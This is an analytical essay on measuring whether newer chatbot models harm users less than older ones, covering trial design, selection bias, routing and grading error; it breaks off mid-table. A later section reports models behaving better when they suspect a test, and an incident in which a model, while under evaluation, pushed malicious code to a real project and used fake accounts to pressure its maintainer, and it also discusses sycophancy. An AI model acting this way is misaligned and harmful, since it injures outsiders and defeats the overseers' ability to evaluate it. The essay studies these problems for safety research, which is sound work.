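The A/B test probably measured approval correctly, but approval is a poor guide to harm from flattery. The developer had also trained the updated model to win approval, by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward, so the test partly checked whether that training had worked.

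OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Later trials support that diagnosis. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants how engaging their model was, the warmer versions scored 11 points out of 100 higher than the colder ones after the first session, but only 4 points higher after the twentieth. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Yet in their separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, those assigned to a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those assigned to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI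 Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic replies likewise made people more eager to return to the chatbot but less willing to repair a conflict with another person.

OpenAI would probably have benefited from grading the conversations it already had, but not from running a larger A/B test. If the update had raised the share of sycophantic replies from 10% to 20% (invented figures), about 200 graded conversations per group would have been enough to detect the increase.

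### What published trials have compared

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to two generations of a chatbot and compared the harm they suffered. OpenAI's A/B test compared two versions of GPT-4o, but it measured users' approval and use, and the company has not released the data.

The closest trial involving GPT-4o gave that model to every participant. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, an MIT and OpenAI project, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or speak, and to discuss a certain kind of topic. People who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, even after adjusting for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. But the trial did not randomly assign how long people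 spent with the chatbot, so this result has the same weakness as a count from logs.

Trials that alter one trait of a single model come closer to answering the question, because warmth and sycophancy are among the traits on which GPT-4o differs from its successors. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer versions made people sadder each week when their conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100. They found no effect on emotional health, with a confidence interval of only 0.05 standard deviations either way. So a month with a warm chatbot probably makes little difference to the mental health of the average adult. But the average effect is almost no evidence about rare, serious harm, since one badly hurt person among 2,000 would barely change it.

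### Forced switches in place of trials

Developers sometimes move millions of people from one model to another at once. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users after complaints that GPT-5 lacked the rapport people had built with the old model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026. Users did not choose the date of either removal, so researchers can treat each one as a *natural experiment*, an outside event that partly substitutes for random assignment.

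Comparing harm before and after a change of model is not enough, because other things change too. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a trial on a design platform that changed its AI model while the trial was running. In the control group, the rate of server errors fell from 1.3% to 0.3%. The paper does not attribute the whole fall to the new model, because traffic and the season had also changed.

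A *difference-in-differences* comparison deals with shared changes by subtracting the change among people who did not switch:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{switched}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{did not switch}}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that undesired responses fall from 60 to 40 per 10,000 users a week among people who lose the old model, and from 20 to 15 among everyone else. Subtracting the second fall from the first gives an estimated reduction of 15 from the switch. This assumes that both groups would have seen the same absolute fall without it. If they would instead have seen the same percentage fall, the first group would have dropped to 45 anyway, and the switch would have prevented only 5. When one group starts with three times the other's rate, the estimate can depend more on this assumption than on the data, so researchers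 need several months of earlier rates to see which pattern the groups followed.

GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 suits this method better than the August 2025 switch to GPT-5. The August switch replaced the default model, so few ChatGPT users stayed on an unchanged one. In February, almost everyone was already using a newer model and could serve as a comparison. Researchers could also use GPT-4o's return for paying users, as long as they compare all paying users with all free users. Comparing the people who went back to GPT-4o with those who didn't would reintroduce selection bias.

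The most careful public study of a forced switch is Hua (2026), *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users moved to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Hua followed 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of code changes accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Developers did not always use Fable 5 when they had access. Correcting for this raises the estimate to 2.7 points for changes made with Fable 5, which is also compatible with no effect.

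A study of harm could borrow two features of this design. The first is that access to Fable 5 stopped and later resumed. A steady trend is unlikely to produce a rate that moves one way and then returns. The second is a placebo test, in which Hua compared the weeks before Fable 5's release with the suspension. The group had no access to the model in either period, so the difference should be about zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to 1.1. This is compatible with zero but larger than the main estimate, so a bias as big as the effect remains possible. A study of harm would also need far more than 297 people.

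Another complication with forced switches is that the change itself upsets people. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases in which a company altered or removed an AI companion, including the withdrawal of GPT-4o. For 19 of them, it analyses 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after, using unrelated forums to allow for general trends. On the day of a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11%, though the interval for the second figure includes zero. Changes that removed or restricted something people relied on for the relationship had a larger effect on suicidal expression.

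These are changes in what forum members write, and some of the rise may come from upset people posting more. But if the distress is real, a count of harm in the first two weeks could make a safer successor look worse than the model it replaced. Users also behave unusually at first. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 varied their wording much more in their first sessions with the new model than in their last sessions with the old one. Researchers should therefore report the first weeks separately and follow people for months.

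Most research on GPT-5's arrival measures feelings about the switch. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) found that Reddit comments became slightly more negative after the release. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that at least 30.5% of 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 in its first week involved therapy, companionship or other emotional use. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that many users objected to losing working methods they had built around GPT-4o, and to having no choice. These findings are evidence about the downsides of taking a model away, but they don't show whether the people who lost GPT-4o came to more or less harm afterwards.

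### Is it right to leave people on the old model?

If a developer thinks the old model is more dangerous, leaving a random group of users on it is hard to defend. They bear a risk so that others can learn something, and users in crisis may be unable to judge whether to accept it.

The objection is weaker when informed people disagree about which model is safer, a condition that medical researchers call *equipoise*. The choice between GPT-4o and GPT-5 probably met this condition in October 2025, when OpenAI's clinicians and the Center for Countering Digital Hate had reached opposite results. The objection is also weaker when participants already use the old model and would otherwise have stayed on it, because the trial then moves nobody to a riskier model. It is strongest when a group is kept on the old model after everyone else has moved. Switching models also has risks, as the findings of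 Do and colleagues suggest, so neither group is entirely safe.

A trial can also have an independent committee that reviews the results at set times and ends the trial early if one model is clearly doing more harm. The committee needs a stricter threshold than usual, because testing five times at the 5% level gives about a 14% chance of a false alarm when the models are equally safe. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each review brings the overall chance back to 5%. The committee may reasonably stop the trial on weaker evidence when the events are deaths.

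Excluding people at high risk protects them, but it leaves out the people for whom the question matters most and requires a larger trial. If 1% of users account for half of all harmful events, excluding them roughly halves the rate of such events and doubles the number of conversations needed. The developer would have to give those users whichever model has the stronger safeguards and study them another way, for example by replaying their conversations.

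Kirk and colleagues took reasonable precautions. They had ethical approval and informed consent, monitored participants throughout, and gave them a button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical faults. Asking for consent in a commercial product would exclude users who refuse, and they may differ from those who agree. But OpenAI already runs A/B tests on models it is considering for release. Grading those conversations for harm, as well as counting thumbs-up ratings, would not put any more users on a riskier model.

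## Are the two models' users comparable?

No published trial compares two generations of models, so evidence on whether GPT-4o did more harm in use than GPT-5 has to come from records of people who chose their model or whom OpenAI moved to one. Statisticians can adjust these records for known differences between the two groups, but it is unclear whether the adjusted results would match those of a randomized trial. This matters most for the rarest harms, because a trial would need tens of millions of people to detect a difference in deaths.

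### Overall rates can rank the models wrongly

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the old model's users are vulnerable (severely depressed, for example), compared with 2% of the new model's users. Everyone sends the same number of messages, and the new model gives undesired responses one and a half times as often as the old one, both to vulnerable users and to everyone else.

| Invented example | Old model | New model |
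|---|---|---|
| Share of users who are vulnerable | 10% | 2% |
| Failure rate with vulnerable users | 2% | 3% |
| Failure rate with other users | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.29% | 0.207% |
| Failure rate if both served the old model's users | 0.29% | 0.435% |

The old model's overall rate is 0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.29%, and the new one's is 0.02 × 3% + 0.98 × 0.15% = 0.207%. A developer who compared only these two figures would retire the old model, even though it is safer for both groups of users. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because both models fail most often with vulnerable people, who are five times as common among the old model's users.

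*Standardisation* recalculates the two rates as if both models had served the same mix of people. If $w_s$ is the share of group $s$ among the old model's users, and $r_s$ is the new model's failure rate in that group, the new model's standardised rate is

$$\sum_s w_s\, r_s = 0.10 \times 3\% + 0.90 \times 0.15\% = 0.435\%.$$

Moving the old model's users to its successor would therefore raise their failure rate by half. Standardising to the new model's users instead gives failure rates of 0.138% for the old model and 0.207% for the new one. The ratio is the same, but the gap is less than half as large, so the choice of standard matters. A decision about retirement should use the old model's users, because they are the ones who would switch models.

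Real chatbot data contain similar reversals. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) analysed 777,453 English conversations from 2023 with 25 models. Within conversations, users were more likely to turn hostile just after the model had apologised, a pattern that held for 20 of 23 models. Yet users were least hostile after replies from the models that apologised most. Neither pattern shows how an apology affects users, since a model usually apologises when something has already gone wrong. But an analyst who saw only one total per model would wrongly infer that, within conversations, users were less likely to turn hostile just after an apology.

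Drug-safety researchers have faced this problem for decades, because doctors often give a new drug to patients for whom the old one seemed too risky, a practice called *channelling*. A well-documented case involves rofecoxib and celecoxib, painkillers introduced around 1999 that were expected to be gentler on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs. In VIGOR, a randomised trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis, rofecoxib caused roughly half as many ulcers, bleeds and similar events as the older drug naproxen. But British prescribing records showed that doctors gave the new drugs disproportionately to patients who had already had stomach trouble, so simply counting bleeds among each drug's users would have understated the new drugs' advantage. Researchers could adjust for this because the records included each patient's history of stomach problems. A similar adjustment for the psychiatric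 history of AI users would be harder, because chat logs rarely include it.

### How people end up on one model or the other

Some people stay on an old model because they like it. After August 2025, only paying users who picked GPT-4o from a menu could use it in ChatGPT, and people who talked to it for companionship were probably more likely to do so than people who used it for spreadsheets. The same kind of selection occurs with newer models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the company moved paying users whose setting was "Latest" to GPT-6 but left those who had explicitly selected GPT-5.6 Sol on that model, so everyone still set to the older model chose it.

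Users write the first message of a conversation before the model has replied, so comparing first messages gives an idea of how much a model's audience can matter. Zeng and colleagues measured how often a moderation filter flagged users' messages for harassment or hate. The share flagged ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across 24 models for first messages, but only from 0.34% to 2.26% for messages that followed a reply. Most of the difference between the models therefore came from who used them and what they wanted. In much of the flagged text, users were requesting toxic content rather than abusing the model. The conversations come from public demonstration and testing sites where people often tried to provoke the models, so the spread among ChatGPT's models is probably smaller. A returning user's first message may also reflect earlier conversations with the same model.

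Usage limits also affect which people use each model. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* reports that, at launch, free users could send GPT-5 ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to GPT-5 mini. The limit for Plus subscribers was 80 messages in three hours. Much of the mini model's traffic therefore came from people already in a long or busy session. If distressed people are more likely than others to send an eleventh message, the mini model will look worse than GPT-5 even if it responds equally well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes a similar switch for Plus and the cheaper Go plan after 160 messages in three hours.

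This has since changed for free users. In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model of its generation, the default for them, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* now lists unlimited everyday text messages. The model a person gets therefore depends less on how much they write and more on whether they pay. Heavy users can still drop to an older generation when they reach a limit. For example, subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro continue on GPT-5.6.

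The subject of a question can also determine which model answers it. A person may ask a fast model for recipes and switch to a slower one to ask about a worrying blood test result. Standardising by topic helps, but only if the topics are narrow enough. "Health" is too broad because it covers both a question about vitamins and one about chest pain.

Growth in the user base makes successive models harder to compare. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025, and OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a figure of 1 billion for August 2026. So at least a fifth of the people who used it in a given week that August had not been weekly users the previous autumn. Late adopters may be older, less used to chatbots or more trusting of them, and each of these traits could change how often a conversation goes wrong.

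The effects of a new release are hard to separate from those of seasons and news. The ChatGPT samples that Williams and colleagues used for their replays cover separate periods, from 7 August to 11 November 2025 for GPT-5, from 12 November to 9 December for GPT-5.1, and from 11 December to 31 January for GPT-5.2. Any difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in real use could therefore partly reflect the Christmas holidays, when loneliness and family conflict may change what people talk about. Williams and colleagues list world events, seasonal patterns and new connections to outside software among the things that can change what users send.

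If harm is measured by users' ratings, the users' standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) followed votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.52 to 3.75 percentage points a month, depending on the language of the prompt. Changes to the voting page do not appear to explain the rise, because most had little effect and the significant ones lowered the share. If thumbs-down ratings in a product drifted at the same pace, a successor judged six months after the old model would have a thumbs-down rate 9 to 22 percentage points higher even if it were equally good.

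### Harmed users who leave

A model can also appear safer because the people it harmed have stopped using it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people start on each model. In each group, 100 people have a 50% chance of a harmful event each week and the other 900 have a 1% chance. Both models produce 59 events in the first week, a rate of 5.9%. All of the old model's users stay, but the 59 people harmed by the new model leave. In the second week, only 50 of the new model's 941 remaining users are high-risk, so its rate falls to 3.6%. The old model's rate is still 5.9%, although the two models are equally dangerous.

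Some evidence suggests that whether users continue a conversation depends on both the model and its response. A chatbot's wording is partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical requests. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used this randomness to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, for requests that a moderation filter had rated as at least slightly risky. The main analysis covers 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

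These figures describe people who ended a conversation, and many may have come back the next day. Still, if a cautious successor drives away people with risky requests, later counts of harm will include fewer of them. The effect also depends on the audience. For GPT-4o, it was 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky messages and larger in a sample of general traffic. An estimate of departures among all users could therefore be far off for an old model's loyal users.

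The old model can also look less harmful than it is because some users have left. Those still using GPT-4o in January 2026, for example, had kept using it for months. Anyone it had hurt or frightened early on might have stopped by then.

### A GPT-4o conversation may contain another model's replies

Even perfectly matching the two models' users would not ensure a fair comparison, because the model that answers may not be the one the user chose. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Tests began that month. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Nick Turley explains that the router works message by message, that switches are temporary, and that ChatGPT discloses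 the active model when asked.

Routing can greatly change a model's measured failure rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who selected GPT-4o send 1,000 sensitive messages. The router sends 600 to a reasoning model that fails 2% of the time, and GPT-4o answers the other 400 and fails 10% of the time, for a total of 12 + 40 = 52 failures. If the log records only the user's selection, GPT-4o's failure rate would appear to be 5.2%, about half the real 10%. GPT-4o would also appear to improve suddenly in late September, although it had not changed.

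Counting only the replies that GPT-4o wrote does not fully solve the problem. The router diverts the messages with the clearest signs of distress, so the messages left to GPT-4o are no longer typical of what its users send. Restricting an analysis to conversations that used only one model has a similar drawback. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did this in their comparison of health conversations and kept 92.7% of the total. This assigns each conversation to the right model, but from September 2025 it probably also excludes many of the conversations in which the router switched models.

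People who use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API probably avoid the router. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, which compared chatbots in ChatGPT and through the API, found no indication that the router operates in the API. One of the project's research assistants noted that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had calmed a conversation down, encouraged sleep and referred the user to outside help, which "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5 than 4o". Routing could explain this, but a single conversation could also have gone well by chance.

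OpenAI has also changed its ordinary routing, which chooses between fast and reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the company removed this router for free users and subscribers to its $5 plan, who then got GPT-5.2 Instant by default. One name can also cover two models, as it did in August 2026, when OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats but not in its Work and Codex products. Logs therefore need to record the exact version that wrote each reply, the model the user selected, and the system prompt and filters that were active.

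A developer deciding whether to keep offering GPT-4o with the router in place should count all replies to people who selected GPT-4o, whichever model wrote them. To compare the models alone, the developer can replay the same messages through both with the router switched off.

### Changes while one release is in use

Misbehaviour rates typically vary more within a release than between neighbouring ones, so simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. If a rate often moves by a third from one week to another under the same model, a fall of a third after a new release is weak evidence that the new model is safer. Williams and colleagues found that above the 75th percentile, variation was larger between releases than within them, so a very large change is more likely to reflect the release.

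They caution that system-prompt updates may explain part of the variation. A new prompt can immediately make a model's responses more cautious, and an analyst who doesn't know when the prompt changed could mistake the effect for a shift in what users ask.

Chance probably explains some of the variation too. The main sample for GPT-5 contains about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. At GPT-5's rate of 5.6 unsafe responses on self-harm per 100,000, a typical week's sample would contain about one such response. If the weekly figures come from samples of this size, the measured rate could drop to zero or double by chance. The problem is much smaller for common failures, such as presenting invented facts as true, which GPT-5.2 would have done about 70 times in an average week's sample. It would help to know how much of the typical variation remains after accounting for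 chance.

Comparing two models during the same weeks controls for changes that affect both equally, such as a holiday or a news story. A new system prompt for only one of them would still distort the comparison.

### What standardisation leaves behind

Standardisation corrects only for differences that the developer has measured accurately. In the invented example with vulnerable users, suppose a detector finds only half of them on each model, so the developer counts the other half as not vulnerable. Standardising with these labels gives a rate of 0.32% for the new model and 0.29% for the old one. The adjustment corrects the ranking, but it shows a gap of 0.03 percentage points instead of the true 0.145. A slightly worse detector could leave the ranking reversed.

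Developers should measure users' vulnerability from conversations held before the two groups began using different models, or at least from first messages, because the model itself can affect later measurements. If the old model's warmth leads people to confide more, a detector will label more of its users as vulnerable. And if the old model makes people more distressed, adjusting for their current distress will remove part of the harm that the comparison is meant to measure.

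Adjustment also requires each model to have users similar to the other's. No calculation can show how free users would have fared on GPT-4o in December 2025, because none of them could select it then. Kireyev had a similar problem with Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of the risky requests. It answered too few for a precise comparison, and Kireyev left it out of the main results.

When analysts have many characteristics to balance, they often fit two statistical models, one predicting which chatbot a person will use and the other predicting the outcome. Kireyev combines the two in a similar way for refusals. With enough data, this method gives the right answer if either statistical model is correct. But it can't correct for a cause that both leave out, so more elaborate statistics don't resolve the main objection to field data.

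### Comparing a person with themselves, and newcomers with newcomers

Following the same people across both models controls for their lasting traits but not for the reason they switched. Someone might move to the newer model in the month they receive a diagnosis, when their conversations would have become riskier with either model. The method also leaves out people who used only one model, who may include the most loyal users of the old one.

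Usage limits allow a better-controlled version of this comparison. ChatGPT switched free GPT-5 users to the mini model after their tenth message, regardless of what they were about to write. Comparing the ninth and tenth replies with the eleventh and twelfth would keep the person and the session nearly the same. However, some people would stop at the limit, and later messages in a conversation may be harder to answer well.

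Comparing only new users deals with the problem of people who have already left. The researcher follows everyone from their first day on a model and counts early harms even if the person then quits. But the two groups may still differ in why they started on their model. By late 2025, anyone who began using GPT-4o had to pay and then pick it from a menu, so these new users were not typical.

A better comparison would use people who took ChatGPT's default model. Accounts opened in the last week of July 2025 got GPT-4o, and those opened in the third week of August got GPT-5. Comparing each account's first week would remove the effects of users choosing their model and of some having stayed with the old one for months. Other differences between July and August would remain, including publicity around the launch that may have attracted different people. The comparison would also miss harms that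 take months to develop.

A difference-in-differences comparison removes the effects of changes that both groups share, but not of changes that affect only one group during the study. For example, a researcher who compared GPT-4o's users with everyone else over a period that included late September 2025 could mistake the router's effect for GPT-4o's. The average can also change because people leave or join a group, even if no individual's risk has changed, so the researcher should follow the same accounts throughout, including those that become inactive.

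### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

None of these methods can prove that no hidden cause remains, but researchers can calculate how strong one would have to be to explain a result. A common measure is the *E-value*. If one group has a rate $RR$ times as high as the other, with $RR$ above 1,

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

Among people who donated health conversations and used both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the high-risk share was 1.46 times as high with GPT-5.1. The E-value for this ratio is 1.46 + √(1.46 × 0.46), or about 2.3. A hidden cause could explain the whole difference only if it were linked to both the use of GPT-5.1 and a high-risk rating by a ratio of at least 2.3 each. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

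Such a cause is plausible. Conversations about symptoms and specific conditions were roughly four times as likely to be high-risk as general health questions. If 30% of the questions people asked GPT-5 were serious ones that carried four times the risk of others, that share would have to rise to 59% with GPT-5.1 to produce the whole difference. That is a large change for the same people over a few months, but a smaller change combined with longer conversations might be enough. The E-value also doesn't account for chance, and calculating it from the end of the confidence interval closest to "no difference" would give a lower figure.

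An E-value of 2.3 might be fairly reassuring for a drug whose side effects are spread evenly among patients. It is less so for chatbots, because a small group of users may account for much of the harm. In the invented example, vulnerable people are 5 times as common on the old model, and failures are 20 times as common among them. A hidden cause with links of strength $a$ and $b$ can distort a ratio by at most a factor of

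$$\frac{ab}{a+b-1} = \frac{5 \times 20}{5 + 20 - 1} \approx 4.2.$$

The reversal in that example required a distortion by a factor of only 2.1. A developer without good measures of users' vulnerability should therefore be wary of a twofold difference in harm estimated from logs alone.

Kireyev reports a related figure for the study of refusals, the factor by which a hidden cause would have to multiply the odds of a refusal between matched requests to overturn the result. Kireyev treats a factor of 3 or more as strong. That standard suits refusals better than model choice, because the matched requests are nearly identical and the chatbot's random choice of words decides many refusals. People don't choose GPT-4o at random, and two people with similar first messages can have very different reasons for preferring it.

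### Checking the adjustments against a trial

The most direct way to settle the dispute is to compare an adjusted estimate with a randomised one from the same platform. Microsoft had both kinds of data for a Windows feature, which some devices received at random while other users opted in. For a chatbot, the developer would randomly assign some willing users of the old model to either that model or its successor, while people outside the trial chose as usual. Analysts who had not seen the trial's results would then estimate the same difference between the models from the ordinary logs, using the same weeks and the same undesired responses, and standardise it to the people in the trial.

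One close match could be luck, so the developer should repeat the comparison for many kinds of failure and several releases, and commit to each adjusted estimate in advance, as Williams and colleagues did with their revised forecasts for GPT-5.4. The typical gap between the adjusted estimates and the trial results would then show how much error to expect when only logs are available. If adjusted ratios usually fell within 20% of the trial's, a ratio of 1.5 from logs would be credible, but a ratio of 1.1 would mean little. If they were often wrong by a factor of two, neither ratio would be very useful.

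Until someone publishes such a check, adjusted field data can reasonably support a claim that one model is several times as dangerous as another if both served similar people in the same weeks. Such data are a poor substitute for random assignment when the models' danger differs by only a quarter or a half, or when one model replaced the other.

Checking the adjusted logs against a trial would work only for harms common enough for the trial to measure. An adjustment that works for sycophancy may fail for suicide, because the people at risk and their reasons for choosing a model may differ. If OpenAI ran an A/B test of GPT-5 against GPT-4o in the summer of 2025 and kept the conversations, it could grade them for harm now and compare the result with its adjusted logs.

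## Do graded responses reflect harm to people?

Even if two models had identical users, their graded responses would show which one harms people more only if the model that did better on tests also did better in real use, and the responses graders marked as undesired were the ones that led to injuries. There is some evidence on whether tests predict real use, but hardly any on whether undesired responses predict injuries.

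### From a difficult test to real use

OpenAI has both test scores and real-use rates for several releases, so it can check whether its difficult tests predict what happens after a release. Williams and colleagues did this for tests made of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. They looked at nine kinds of forbidden content across three updates (GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4), which gives 27 changes. For each change, they compared the direction predicted by the tests with the direction predicted by replaying ordinary conversations.

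| Direction predicted correctly | Difficult prompts | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 changes | 16 (59%) | 20 (74%) |
| The 13 changes of at least 1.5 times | 7 (54%) | 12 (92%) |

On the large changes, the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, while replay was right 92% of the time. The gap comes from only five changes, all of which replay got right and the difficult prompts got wrong. If the two methods were equally good, a split this one-sided would occur about 6% of the time.

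Three of those five changes concern extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the difficult prompts, so the tests predicted no change. Without extremism, the tests were right on 7 of 10 large changes and replay was right on 9 of 10. The ties are still a weakness, because the rate of extremist content in actual use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But a test that predicts a change in the wrong direction is worse, because a developer who sees no failures at least knows that the test needs harder prompts. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, failures on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in actual use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

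Tests on difficult prompts can also show correctly which model fails less often but be wrong about how large the difference is. On self-harm, the failure rate on these prompts fell by 82% from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, from 7.2% to 1.3%. In real use, it fell by about a third, from 5.5 to 3.7 per 100,000. The real-use figures are based on only about 11 unsafe responses by GPT-5.1 and 26 by GPT-5.4, so the true fall is uncertain, but they are hard to reconcile with a fall of 82%. Perhaps the difficult prompts resemble only some of the messages on which models fail, and OpenAI's improvements helped most with messages of that kind.

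Williams and colleagues also used the difficult-prompt scores to forecast GPT-5.4's actual rates. Replay's forecasts were closer for six of the nine kinds of content. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected an error that had put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage. The correction weakened the evidence for replay's advantage, raising the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047, and they no longer describe the result as confirmatory.

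The nine kinds of content do not include delusions or emotional reliance, which matter most for GPT-4o. The best available check for these is OpenAI's October 2025 report, which gives both test scores and estimated changes in real traffic for two versions of GPT-5.

| August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | Fall in failures on automated tests | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 89% | 65% |
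| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 94% | about 80% |

Here the tests got the direction of the change right in all three areas and its size roughly right. This is encouraging, but failures in both columns are defined by the guides that OpenAI also used in training, so a model that had learned to follow the guides would improve on both.

### Models that recognise a test

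A test can also mislead if a model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seem to have driven most of these judgments.

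These figures probably overstate the problem for tests about mental health. The conventional tests consisted of mathematics, coding, and situations designed to tempt a model into cheating or scheming. OpenAI points out that many of its other tests use messages from real users, which are harder for a model to recognise as tests. The prompts that the Center for Countering Digital Hate wrote to compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 may be easier to recognise, but no one appears to have published a measurement of this.

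A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a possible test of its conduct in 1.2% of cases in one group of misbehaviour tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% in real traffic.

Awareness of being tested distorts a comparison most when one model suspects tests more often than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models fail 10% of the time when they take the user to be real and 2% of the time when they suspect a test. If the old model suspects a test in 5% of cases and the new one in 60%, their measured failure rates will be 9.6% and 5.2%. The new model would appear almost twice as safe, even though both would treat real users equally well.

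The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, encountered this problem when it compared versions of Claude. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills with live internet access, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), nobody was harmed.

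Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rates for three newer Claude models were 1% (Opus 5), 0.3% (Mythos 5.1) and zero (Opus 5.5). But the newer models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, a possibility that appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

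Opus 5.5 never delivered an attack, including in any runs where its reasoning showed no suspicion of a test. This is some evidence of a real improvement. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the runs where Opus 5.5 showed no suspicion may have given it less reason to attack.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack in the belief that nobody real will suffer. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. Dismissing such attacks entirely would be a mistake, because Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated in the original incident, and the target was a real person.

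Asking a model about its intentions doesn't solve the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the original incident from a summary of the work so far. They added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. Even when the summary also contained an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

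An older model may also get a good score because it lacks the skill to do damage. Opus 4.8 delivered malicious code in only 8% of runs, but when it stopped before delivering it, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles.

These results come from hacking tasks, so they provide little direct evidence about how a chatbot treats someone in distress, but they show that a large fall in a test score can be hard to interpret. More realistic tests would help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Replaying real conversations makes chat tests similarly realistic.

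### When failures are rare, small grading errors matter

Responses from realistic conversations still have to be graded, and a grader who is right 99.9% of the time can badly distort a comparison of rare failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader catches 90% of undesired responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable ones, and that the old model gives 50 undesired responses per 100,000 and the new one 25.

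| Invented example, per 100,000 responses | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Undesired responses | 50 | 25 |
| Undesired responses that the grader catches | 45 | 22.5 |
| Acceptable responses that the grader wrongly flags | 100 | 100 |
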